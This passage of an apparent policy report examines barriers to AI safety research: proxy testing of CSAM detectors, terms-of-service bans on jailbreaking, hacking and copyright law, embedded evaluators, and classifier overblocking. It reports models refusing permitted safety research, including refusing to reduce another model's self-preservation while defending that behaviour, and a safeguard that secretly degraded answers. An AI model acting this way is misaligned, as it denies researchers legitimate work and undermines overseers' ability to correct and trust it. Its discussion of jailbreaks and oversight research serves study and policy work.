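They then tested 18 real CSAM add-ons for one base model, 34 for another and 74 for a third, all of which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. Gaussian probing identified every one. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless files for the first two models and 4.21% for the third, where computing and security limits allowed only 4 noise samples instead of 512. It also flagged roughly 2 to 4% of the adult files, although some of those may have been trained on CSAM.

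This is a rare check of a proxy against the real target, and the result is mixed. Gaussian probing worked on both. The raw-weight method performed almost as well on the Civitai proxy but much worse on real CSAM files, with scores between 0.68 and 0.87. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to having so few examples for so many measurements. The proxy helped the team choose a method, but the final classifier also had to be trained on real CSAM add-ons, so a group without access to those files could not have built the same detector.

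The sample is also small. Even if the 18 files were a random sample of such add-ons, finding all of them would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 15%. The team presents the result as evidence that the files are separable and does not claim near-perfect detection in use.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) classifies add-ons from their weights, without running the model. The change an add-on makes to a layer's weights is a matrix, and linear algebra can extract the direction in which that matrix pushes the layer's output most strongly. The team, at the UK's AI Security Institute, joins these directions across layers and trains a classifier on the result. In tests using only harmless add-ons trained on synthetic faces, the classifier distinguished children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993. On 270 add-ons trained on mixtures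 of adult and child faces, its child score rose steadily with the share of child images. It made no confident errors on 627 files about unrelated subjects such as birds and textures.

These results are good, but they address only half of the problem because the proxy covers age and leaves out sexual content. An add-on trained on portraits for a children's clothing catalogue would presumably be classified as a child file, so a platform would still need some way to tell which of those files are abusive. Africa and colleagues say that their tests do not guarantee success on real CSAM add-ons.

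Loss-based outlier detection relies on how these models are trained, which is to predict the noise added to an image. An add-on trained on a certain character should improve those predictions for pictures of that character. In *What Lurks Within?*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) measure the prediction error with and without the add-on, first on unrelated images to learn what differences are normal, then on a few images of the concept in question. If the difference for the concept is unusual, they conclude that the add-on has learned it.

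The method was about 92% accurate on 320 models the team trained on celebrities and cartoon characters. On 690 models from Civitai, accuracy ranged from 93% for film subjects to 97% for cartoons. The test used ten matching and ten unrelated images for each Civitai model, so the published precision and recall imply false-positive rates of about 8% for films and 3% for cartoons.

For CSAM, however, the method needs images that most testers cannot legally possess. Suriyakumar and colleagues rejected it for this reason. Although the method worked with cartoon characters, an ordinary hosting site could not lawfully use it to test for CSAM.

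### What a false-positive rate means for a hosting site

When few files are harmful, a detector with a low false-positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a site receives 100,000 add-ons, of which 100 produce CSAM. A detector that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 999 innocent files, so only about 9% of the flagged files will be harmful. At the 4.21% false-positive rate from the Gaussian probing study, it would flag about 4,200 innocent files, and the harmful share would fall to 2.3%.

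The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and the true share could be higher or lower. With these numbers the detector would still be useful, because it would clear almost 99% of the uploads. But the site would have about 1,100 flagged files left to sort, and the law forbids the obvious check, which is to run each one. Reviewers would have to rely on other evidence, such as the uploader's description or the training records inside the file, which are often thin. Africa and colleagues examined 63,288 add-ons from one large platform and found detailed training records in only 21%. If the site instead deleted every flagged file, it would remove about ten innocent files for each harmful one.

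### Missing examples and missing benchmarks

Filters on prompts and pictures have a related problem. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, the web companion to a position paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, explains that accurate classifiers need data from real offenders, which most organisations don't have. Red teams can invent prompts, but offenders may write quite different ones. The filters are also hard to compare because there is no public benchmark. If one company reports that its filter catches 99% of bad requests and another reports 95%, the first may have used an easier test.

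The same shortage affects several other defences. Researchers can sometimes recover training images from a model, which might reveal whether it learned from CSAM, but current techniques rely on prompts that would break US law. Methods for making a model resist harmful fine-tuning often require training it on the harmful task. Proxies can help researchers develop such defences, but someone still has to check whether the finished version works on the real material.

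Mai and colleagues want research on whether results from proxies carry over to the real threat, including which proxies support valid conclusions and when they fail. They propose that authorised organisations repeat proxy-based experiments on real data. They also identify a gap in detection methods for intimate images of adults made without consent. Existing methods detect that an add-on specialises in a category, such as pornography, but a victim needs to know whether it specialises in producing images of her.

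Africa and colleagues found two other moderately effective ways to evade their detector, and withheld the details to avoid helping offenders. That decision is reasonable, but it means other researchers cannot easily test how serious the weakness is.

### How far proxies can replace the forbidden test

Proxies can often show that a safeguard is inadequate. A developer who learns that a model can draw adult nudity and readily combines children with other concepts already has reason to change it or delay its release, and generating an abusive picture would add little to that decision. The filtering study gives developers of downloadable models good reason not to rely on child filtering alone, even though nobody generated anything illegal.

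It is much harder to show with proxies that a product is safe. The product's filters may respond differently to real requests, and offenders may use tools or prompts that the testers did not think of. Developers could close part of this gap without illegal images, for instance by sending forbidden prompts to a text filter with the image generator disconnected. But they can't test a filter that inspects finished images this way, because the test would produce no images for it to inspect.

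Tests involving adults can directly measure how often services comply with harmful requests. Mai and colleagues describe an audit that asked 155 face-swap services to put faces into nude images, and 70% complied. Requests for harmless pictures could not have revealed this rate, because the services had no reason to refuse them.

For these reasons, proxies can probably replace much of the forbidden testing while a model or detector is being developed, but less of it when certifying the finished product. Some of the remaining checks may need only limited access to illegal material. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested their detector on 126 CSAM add-ons without possessing the files or generating a picture. Checking whether a finished image generator blocks CSAM would be harder, because the tester would have to try to make it produce some.

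## Permission to test: terms of service, hacking law and copyright law

Most tests of AI systems carry less legal risk than tests involving sexual abuse imagery. A researcher can usually ask a chatbot for a phishing email, or send it matched job applications to see whether it favours men, without producing anything illegal. But the chatbot runs on a company's computers, and the researcher needs the company's permission to use them, which lawyers call authorisation. Companies give it through their terms of service, the contract a user accepts when opening an account, and those terms usually forbid what a red team wants to do.

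A researcher who breaks the terms of service will most likely lose their account, which the company can close in moments without going to court. The company could also sue for breach of contract, but it would have to show what the breach cost, and a researcher who finds and reports a flaw has rarely cost the company much. If a court decided that using a chatbot in a forbidden way amounted to using it without authorisation, the company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law, and in theory a federal prosecutor could bring charges.

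Longpre and colleagues point out that security researchers have already faced legal threats under the act. Their example from generative AI is the copyright suit the New York Times brought against OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI tried to have the suit dismissed, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking. The Times had prompted the model until it produced output it shouldn't, as red teams do, though it was OpenAI's opponent in court rather than a safety researcher.

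### The 2024 proposal for safe harbours

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI developers. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited common forms of safety testing, such as jailbreaks. The seventh developer, Cohere, allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks if testers disclosed their findings responsibly, according to a summary some of the same researchers wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. However, Cohere made no explicit legal promise.

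Several companies already protected people who looked for conventional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. But Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow the rules and still lose the protection if the company disliked the result. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcement decisions, and the team found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

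The team knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, and that Midjourney had suspended the most. It withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so nobody else can count these cases or check what the researchers were doing. The only person it named was Reid Southen, an artist who showed with the AI critic Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so repeated suspensions could cost hundreds of dollars, and its blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

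Southen also co-authored the safe harbour paper. The research at issue concerned copyright, not dangerous uses of the model. The case is good evidence that a company will use its terms against a critic, but weaker evidence that bans have stopped anyone from finding a serious safety problem.

The team's informal discussions with colleagues were more relevant to safety. Some researchers chose tamer attacks to avoid trouble, such as testing text when images or the use of software tools might have revealed more serious failures. Others shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. If this is common, the terms affect which flaws researchers look for as well as how many they find. The team acknowledged that its sample was skewed because it included only people who had chosen to do safety research.

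Alongside the paper, the researchers published an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testing by committing to a legal safe harbour and a technical one. More than 350 people signed it.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would waive the parts of its terms that forbade their work, make no claim under copyright law's ban on circumvention, and treat the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This last promise offers strong protection because authorisation comes from the computer's owner, and an owner who agreed to the testing in advance would have little basis for claiming that the tester broke in. The team thought it most important that the company not have sole discretion to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. In return, researchers would test only the systems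 the company listed, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Under the technical safe harbour, a company would make reasonable efforts not to suspend such researchers, and would reinstate any it had suspended wrongly. Universities or other bodies could vouch for testers and give them access through the institution's API keys, the codes that identify who is sending requests to a model. The company could then trace any misuse to the body that had approved the tester. Meta already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary in a similar arrangement for research on its social media data.

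Longpre and colleagues argue that the safe harbours would not help malicious users, because anyone who broke the rules would lose protection, and researchers would have to be able to justify their actions in court afterwards. This argument is stronger for the legal promise than for protection from suspension. Malicious users would gain nothing from a legal waiver that did not cover them. But someone who obtained a protected account by deception could extract harmful material before anyone reviewed the case, and closing the account afterwards would not undo that.

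### What the terms forbid now

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, cover ChatGPT and its other services for individuals. Users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what a jailbreak does. They also may not reverse engineer the services or try to discover the models' underlying components, except where the law overrides the ban. The terms make no exception for research, so a tester has to rely on a separate promise from the company, such as the safe harbour that OpenAI widened in 2024.

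OpenAI's terms also prohibit users from extracting output automatically. Programmers can send automated requests to OpenAI's models through its API, but the API may not apply the same filters and hidden instructions as ChatGPT. A researcher measuring how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice may need thousands of answers from ChatGPT itself, and few people can collect that many by hand.

Under OpenAI's terms, a business or organisation must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over the organisation's use of the services or violation of the terms. A university might reject a red-teaming project for that reason alone. OpenAI can also enforce a term it has previously ignored, so its lax enforcement in 2024 gave researchers no lasting permission.

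OpenAI also bars individual users from using ChatGPT's output to develop models that compete with it. In June 2025, its services agreement for business customers had the same ban and also prohibited reverse engineering and bypassing safety mitigations, but it allowed a "Permitted Exception" for some model development. An undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* has a similar exception, which lets customers train classifiers on the output as long as they do not distribute or sell the classifiers to others.

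Suppose a university group asks an OpenAI model to label 50,000 messages as threatening or harmless, and trains a small filter on the labels. Under that exception, the group could use the filter but not publish it, so other researchers could not check it or build on it. The clause protects OpenAI's business more than it prevents misuse, and its effect on safety research looks accidental.

Terms of service differ enough between companies to make comparative research awkward. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five forbade "platform abuse", a category that often included breaching a model's guardrails and evading a ban. Anthropic had the most extensive terms, followed by OpenAI. Google had only a few specific clauses in each category, and its rules were harder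 to find because they were spread over several documents. xAI had no specific terms on content that promotes bullying or self-harm.

A longer list of prohibitions is not necessarily worse for researchers. Testers can at least see from Anthropic's detailed terms what the company objects to. When terms are vague, Davidson and colleagues write, researchers have to guess what they mean and hope that their interpretation matches the company's. Companies also change their terms at irregular intervals, so a study that complied when it began may break the rules before it ends.

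Since 2024, the set of leading companies has changed more than the basic rule. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear in both comparisons, and prohibited attempts to defeat their safeguards both times. Davidson and colleagues did not cover Meta, whose Llama 2 model researchers could download and test without an account. Longpre and colleagues found that Meta could still revoke the licence to use the model, and that the licence ended if someone used the model's output in intellectual property litigation.

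### When breaking the terms becomes hacking

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to punish people who break into computers. The act forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" and "exceeding authorized access", which means using legitimate access to obtain information that the person isn't entitled to. A company that sues under the act usually has to show losses of at least $5,000. The cost of investigating the incident can count towards this, so investigating a long jailbreaking campaign could cost enough to meet the threshold even if the researcher damaged nothing.

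The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "exceeding authorized access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, accepted money to look up a licence plate in a police database. Department rules allowed searches only for police work, but his password gave him access to the records. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he had not entered any part of the computer that was closed to him.

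This reasoning helps most people who test chatbots. A user who asks for a phishing email goes through the same gate as one who asks for a recipe, even if the terms of service forbid the first request. The law is less clear when a prompt makes the model reveal its hidden instructions or another customer's data, since the company has tried to close off that information. The Court also left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier or can be a rule in a contract. If a contract is enough, breaking the terms of service could still violate hacking law.

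Returning after a ban is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had acted without authorisation when it kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving the company's cease-and-desist letter, even though users had consented. The court also said that breaking a website's terms is not enough alone for liability under the act. A researcher who opens a second account after a letter from the company's lawyers is therefore much closer to Power Ventures' position than one who does so after an automated suspension.

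The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security research reduces the risk of prosecution but does not change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers only work on "a security flaw or vulnerability". Jailbreaking a model arguably qualifies because it defeats a safeguard, but testing whether a hiring model favours men probably does not, because a biased model can still be secure. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, warn that existing protections may not cover tests for discrimination, toxicity, inaccuracy or synthetic intimate imagery.

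Another part of the 2022 announcement offers some help to people who test for bias. The department listed conduct that does not by itself justify federal charges, including creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites and violating an access restriction in a website's terms. That covers a good deal of auditing that is not usually called security research. In 2024 the department was also exploring protection for people who disclose flaws in AI systems, according to Geiger and Chopra.

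The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue and states can still use their own hacking laws. The department can also withdraw it without asking Congress. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so researchers who rely on the policy today have to trust whoever runs the department during that time. Longpre and colleagues welcome such policies but think that guaranteed protection from criminal charges may require a statute.

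### Copyright law and the 2024 ruling

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress wrote it in 1998 with films and music in mind, but software is also a copyrighted work, and an AI system is partly software. A company can sue someone who breaks the rule, and breaking it wilfully and for commercial advantage or private gain can also be a crime.

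Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant exemptions. Security researchers already had one when a petitioner asked in 2023 for another, to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, supported the idea. The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote in favour of legal protection for AI research.

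The Librarian refused the exemption in 2024, partly because the Copyright Office thought that common testing methods did not need one. In its view, section 1201 does not forbid using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a suspension, or bypassing rate limits, because none of these by itself circumvents an access control the statute covers. Geiger and Chopra call this good news for researchers, although their organisation's allies had asked for the clarification and had reason to present the outcome as a success.

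The refusal may be more useful than an exemption in one respect. An exemption would have protected a defined group for three years, and researchers would then have had to seek its renewal. If the statute does not apply to jailbreaking, a researcher does not need to belong to any group. But the Copyright Office's opinion does not bind a court in the way a statute does, and it does not cover other laws, so the same test can still breach a contract or raise a question under hacking law.

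| What the tester does | OpenAI's 2026 terms | Section 1201 | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a jailbreak prompt | Forbidden | No violation by itself, in the Copyright Office's view | Unsettled, but a weaker claim since *Van Buren* |
| Gets round a limit on requests | Forbidden | No violation by itself, in the Copyright Office's view | Unsettled |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Probably forbidden, as circumventing a restriction | No violation by itself, in the Copyright Office's view | Riskier, especially after a written warning |
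| Breaks encryption on a model to test it for bias | Probably forbidden, as reverse engineering | Probably a violation | Depends largely on whose computer holds the model |

The last row shows where an exemption would still make a difference. For example, a phone app might store an encrypted model on the user's device and use it to screen photographs. A researcher who breaks the encryption to look for a security hole may be able to use the existing exemption. One who breaks it to check whether the model works worse on dark skin probably cannot, even though both might use the same software and do equally little harm.

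The next regular rulemaking is due in 2027. A petition about jailbreaking would probably get the same answer. A petition about research hindered by encryption would have a better chance, because section 1201 actually forbids bypassing encryption.

### Whether companies can wait before banning

Companies have a good argument for suspending accounts before they know why someone is attacking a model. A person extracting instructions for a weapon can finish in an afternoon, and may claim to be a researcher if asked. OpenAI's terms accordingly allow it to suspend a user whose activity "could cause risk or harm", without having to show that the user had bad intent.

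This argument justifies a quick suspension, but not a permanent one or a refusal to explain. A company could suspend an account at once, ask its owner for evidence of a research project, and restore access within a week. OpenAI lets users appeal through its support team, though the terms set no deadline and give research no special weight. The undated *Business Terms* are more generous, committing OpenAI to make reasonable efforts to notify a customer and allow time to fix the problem before suspension. Evidently the company thinks it can sometimes wait to suspend an account, at least for business customers.

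A second argument is that serious researchers do not need protection from bans because companies invite them to test their models. Invited researchers can get much better access than an ordinary account provides. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside organisations early versions of its models, including some with fewer safeguards, and letting several organisations read the models' raw reasoning. Testers using the versions with fewer safeguards could study the models' capabilities without first defeating their filters. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result.

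Longpre and colleagues answer that a company which chooses its own examiners can avoid the most critical ones. They report a strong impression among researchers that knowing an OpenAI employee helped people get into its programmes, and that applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing back. They acknowledge that understaffing may explain some of this. A rejected applicant still has no lawful way to run the test, and the public does not learn that the company turned down the proposal.

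Researchers whom AI companies had not invited to test their models have found important flaws. They showed that safeguards fail in languages with little training data, and that customers could remove a model's safety training through a company's own fine-tuning service. These discoveries are good evidence that testing only by people the companies select is not enough. They also complicate the claim that restrictive terms of service have prevented research, because the researchers made them while those terms were in force.

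Under the 2025 arrangements, assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, according to contract excerpts that OpenAI released. OpenAI says it reviewed their work for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract terms were themselves confidential, so a reader of an assessor's report might not have known what the assessor had agreed to leave out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* under a similar limit, with participating companies approving which non-public information it could disclose.

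### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and invited evaluators to work inside the company. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access". It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

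METR published its first results on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company was using in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement suggests that METR did not publish only what Anthropic wanted.

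The companion report is less reassuring about how much outsiders can check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still have to trust its reading of the evidence they cannot see.

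OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access on 12 September. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's principles for outside assessors, which included giving OpenAI time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

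Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give enough detail to compare these arrangements with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | "Employee-like" | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected alignment tests and records | Selected models, training records and monitoring data |
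| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether the company made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions, and which questions it could not assess |

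Apollo's right to describe the limits is the main improvement on the 2025 contracts. If OpenAI removes the evidence for a conclusion, Apollo can tell readers. Apollo may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often, but readers still don't get the missing facts.

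Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it accepted a serious restriction by agreeing not to publish results about that model. A company may use its most capable models internally before the public can test them, so a review like this may be the only outside check on them. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's managers will see them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approved the staff Transluce sent and decides whether to grant further requests for access.

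Goodfire's interpretability researchers will mainly help OpenAI's own staff find and fix problems during training, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it does little to help the public verify OpenAI's claims.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over the scope of Apollo's work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo wanted to learn whether models tried to subvert their developers' control during training, testing and internal use, and such a narrow scope might leave it unable to answer. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*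 (2026), OpenAI called the claim a mischaracterisation. The public heard about the disagreement while the pilot was still running because Apollo had negotiated the right to discuss its working conditions.

Embedded evaluators and independent researchers also tend to study different things. The OpenAI pilots concentrate on whether models deceive or work against their developers and whether the company would notice. They are not designed to test whether ChatGPT gives worse answers in Yoruba or whether an image generator copies artists' work. Researchers who want to study those questions will mostly still use ordinary accounts, under the standard terms of service.

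## Safeguards that also stop safety researchers

A researcher can have a valid account, break no law or contract, and still get no help from the model. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many also run separate classifiers that block requests the model would have answered. Both safeguards block work that resembles misuse as well as misuse itself.

### How a refusal and a classifier work

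A trained refusal is part of the model itself. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it also declines similar requests it has never seen. Because the model produces a refusal the way it produces any other answer, whether it refuses can depend on the whole conversation, including the user's reasons for asking. It may also refuse only part of a request, such as by giving advice on an experiment but not writing the code.

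A classifier scores how likely each request or answer is to belong to a forbidden category. If the score is above the company's chosen threshold, the system blocks the request, regardless of how the model would have responded. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent work. Some systems then pass the request to another model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, explains that when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology.

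Developers build both safeguards from examples of misuse, and safety research often contains the same words. For instance, a team testing whether a model would deceive its developers has to write scenarios in which the model would benefit from deception, and the text alone may not show that the scenarios are for research.

Researchers who honestly state their purpose may be refused more often. *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* describes a small test that asked four models to rewrite 100 harmful queries as safe ones, over three runs. The models were from the Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 generations, and their developers have since replaced all four. Adding the phrase increased refusals in some of them. This may be because people seeking harmful material often claim to be researchers, so the phrase resembles misuse.

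### How a low error rate can hide a high one

Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmless requests in a day. A research group studying jailbreaks sends 500 of them, and the classifier wrongly blocks 40% of the group's requests but only 0.1% of everyone else's. That blocks 200 of the group's requests and about 1,000 from all other users. The overall false-positive rate is 0.12%, compared with 0.10% without the group, so a company watching only the overall rate would hardly notice that it was blocking 40% of the group's requests.

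Long tasks make the problem worse. A coding agent might send 50 requests to run one experiment. If each request had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly blocked, the agent would finish without interruption only about 8% of the time (0.95^50).

The safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, triggered at very different rates depending on who was asking. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions never fell back to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives figures from outside evaluators. Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its ten-test index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

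These figures are compatible because each covers a different mix of requests. A safeguard can also interfere with measurement. Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers, so its score described a blend of two models. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and then 5.2.

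### Models that declined safety research

The most detailed evidence about trained refusals comes from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The researchers put Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated scenarios, with another model playing the user. They found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to do the research.

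The purpose of the research mattered most. For example, both models refused far more often when the task was to reduce another model's self-preservation than when it was to improve its mathematics. Telling the models that the research would change them made no overall difference. Some refusals included a defence of the behaviour that the research was meant to reduce, and others included a statement that humans should approve or carry out such work. Opus 4.1 refused much less, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

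The refusal rates in this study are probably higher than an ordinary researcher would have seen. The team chose the safety topics partly because earlier versions of the models had reacted unusually to them. It also told the model playing the user to convince the assistant that the task was against its interests. When the team removed this pressure from the general research tasks, Sonnet 4.5 refused less, but the Opus 4.5 preview refused slightly more.

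Models also refused to help with two of the team's own research tasks. Sonnet 4.5 declined to reformat some text describing the study's scenarios, objecting to research that involved deception or measured harmful capabilities. It also declined at first to help edit transcripts for an experiment on whether models can tell that they are being tested. It later agreed, but the Opus 4.5 preview did not. Souly and colleagues call such cases rare and anecdotal. Still, reformatting text is among the most harmless research tasks, so refusing to do it prevented no misuse.

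Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer versions of all four models, and this problem seems to have shrunk. In an April 2026 follow-up, UK AISI found almost no refusals of safety research by Claude Mythos Preview or a pre-release version of Opus 4.7. This suggests developers can correct a trained refusal fairly quickly once someone measures it.

### What biology and cybersecurity researchers met

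Security researchers and biologists have been blocked by classifiers more than by trained refusals. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), by a security red teamer, describes how new safeguards interrupted work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in April 2026. The security site AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude would not analyse a computer worm until Anthropic had vetted the site's application. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes reports of Fable 5 blocking ordinary technical language and even one-word greetings. These scattered complaints show that the safeguards stopped legitimate work, but they can't show how often.

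Anthropic openly accepts that its safeguards block some legitimate work. Its general models "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic also said that Fable would keep blocking professional biology and drug development queries while the company set up an access programme for life scientists. When the company brought Fable 5 back after a forced withdrawal, it added a classifier that, by its own account, stopped a reported bypass in over 99% of cases. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes the company's admission that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In the system card (technical report) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said that it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's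 had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

Later changes reduced the number of blocked requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that biology blocks fell by about 85% in August, though virology and toxicology stayed off limits. Pogorelec reported that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology.

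A fall in blocks could mean that the classifier makes fewer mistakes or that it misses more misuse. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before, which would mean the classifier makes fewer mistakes. But the percentages don't show what share of the remaining blocks are mistakes, or how many of them affect people doing safety research.

### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

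At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard against helping people build advanced language models, because Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the model would still answer such requests, but the system would make its answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

For a researcher, a hidden limit is worse than a refusal. A researcher who gets a refusal knows that a result is missing, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may record it as the model's best effort and publish a wrong estimate of what the model can do. Safety researchers often train and modify language models themselves, so they had reason to suspect that they were in the 0.03%. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports critics' fears that the limits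 would prevent academics from benchmarking the model or using it for AI research in the public interest.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of publishing it. It made the limits visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely.

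### Who can apply for fewer blocks

Vetted access gives approved users capabilities that a company withholds from the public. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

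Fable and Mythos perform nearly the same on most other work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

OpenAI has similar programmes. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

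| Programme | Who may apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only, with up to 75 users | Authorised attempts to break into systems, and writing the tools for them |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only, with up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
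| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science researchers and organisations | Biology work that Fable blocks |
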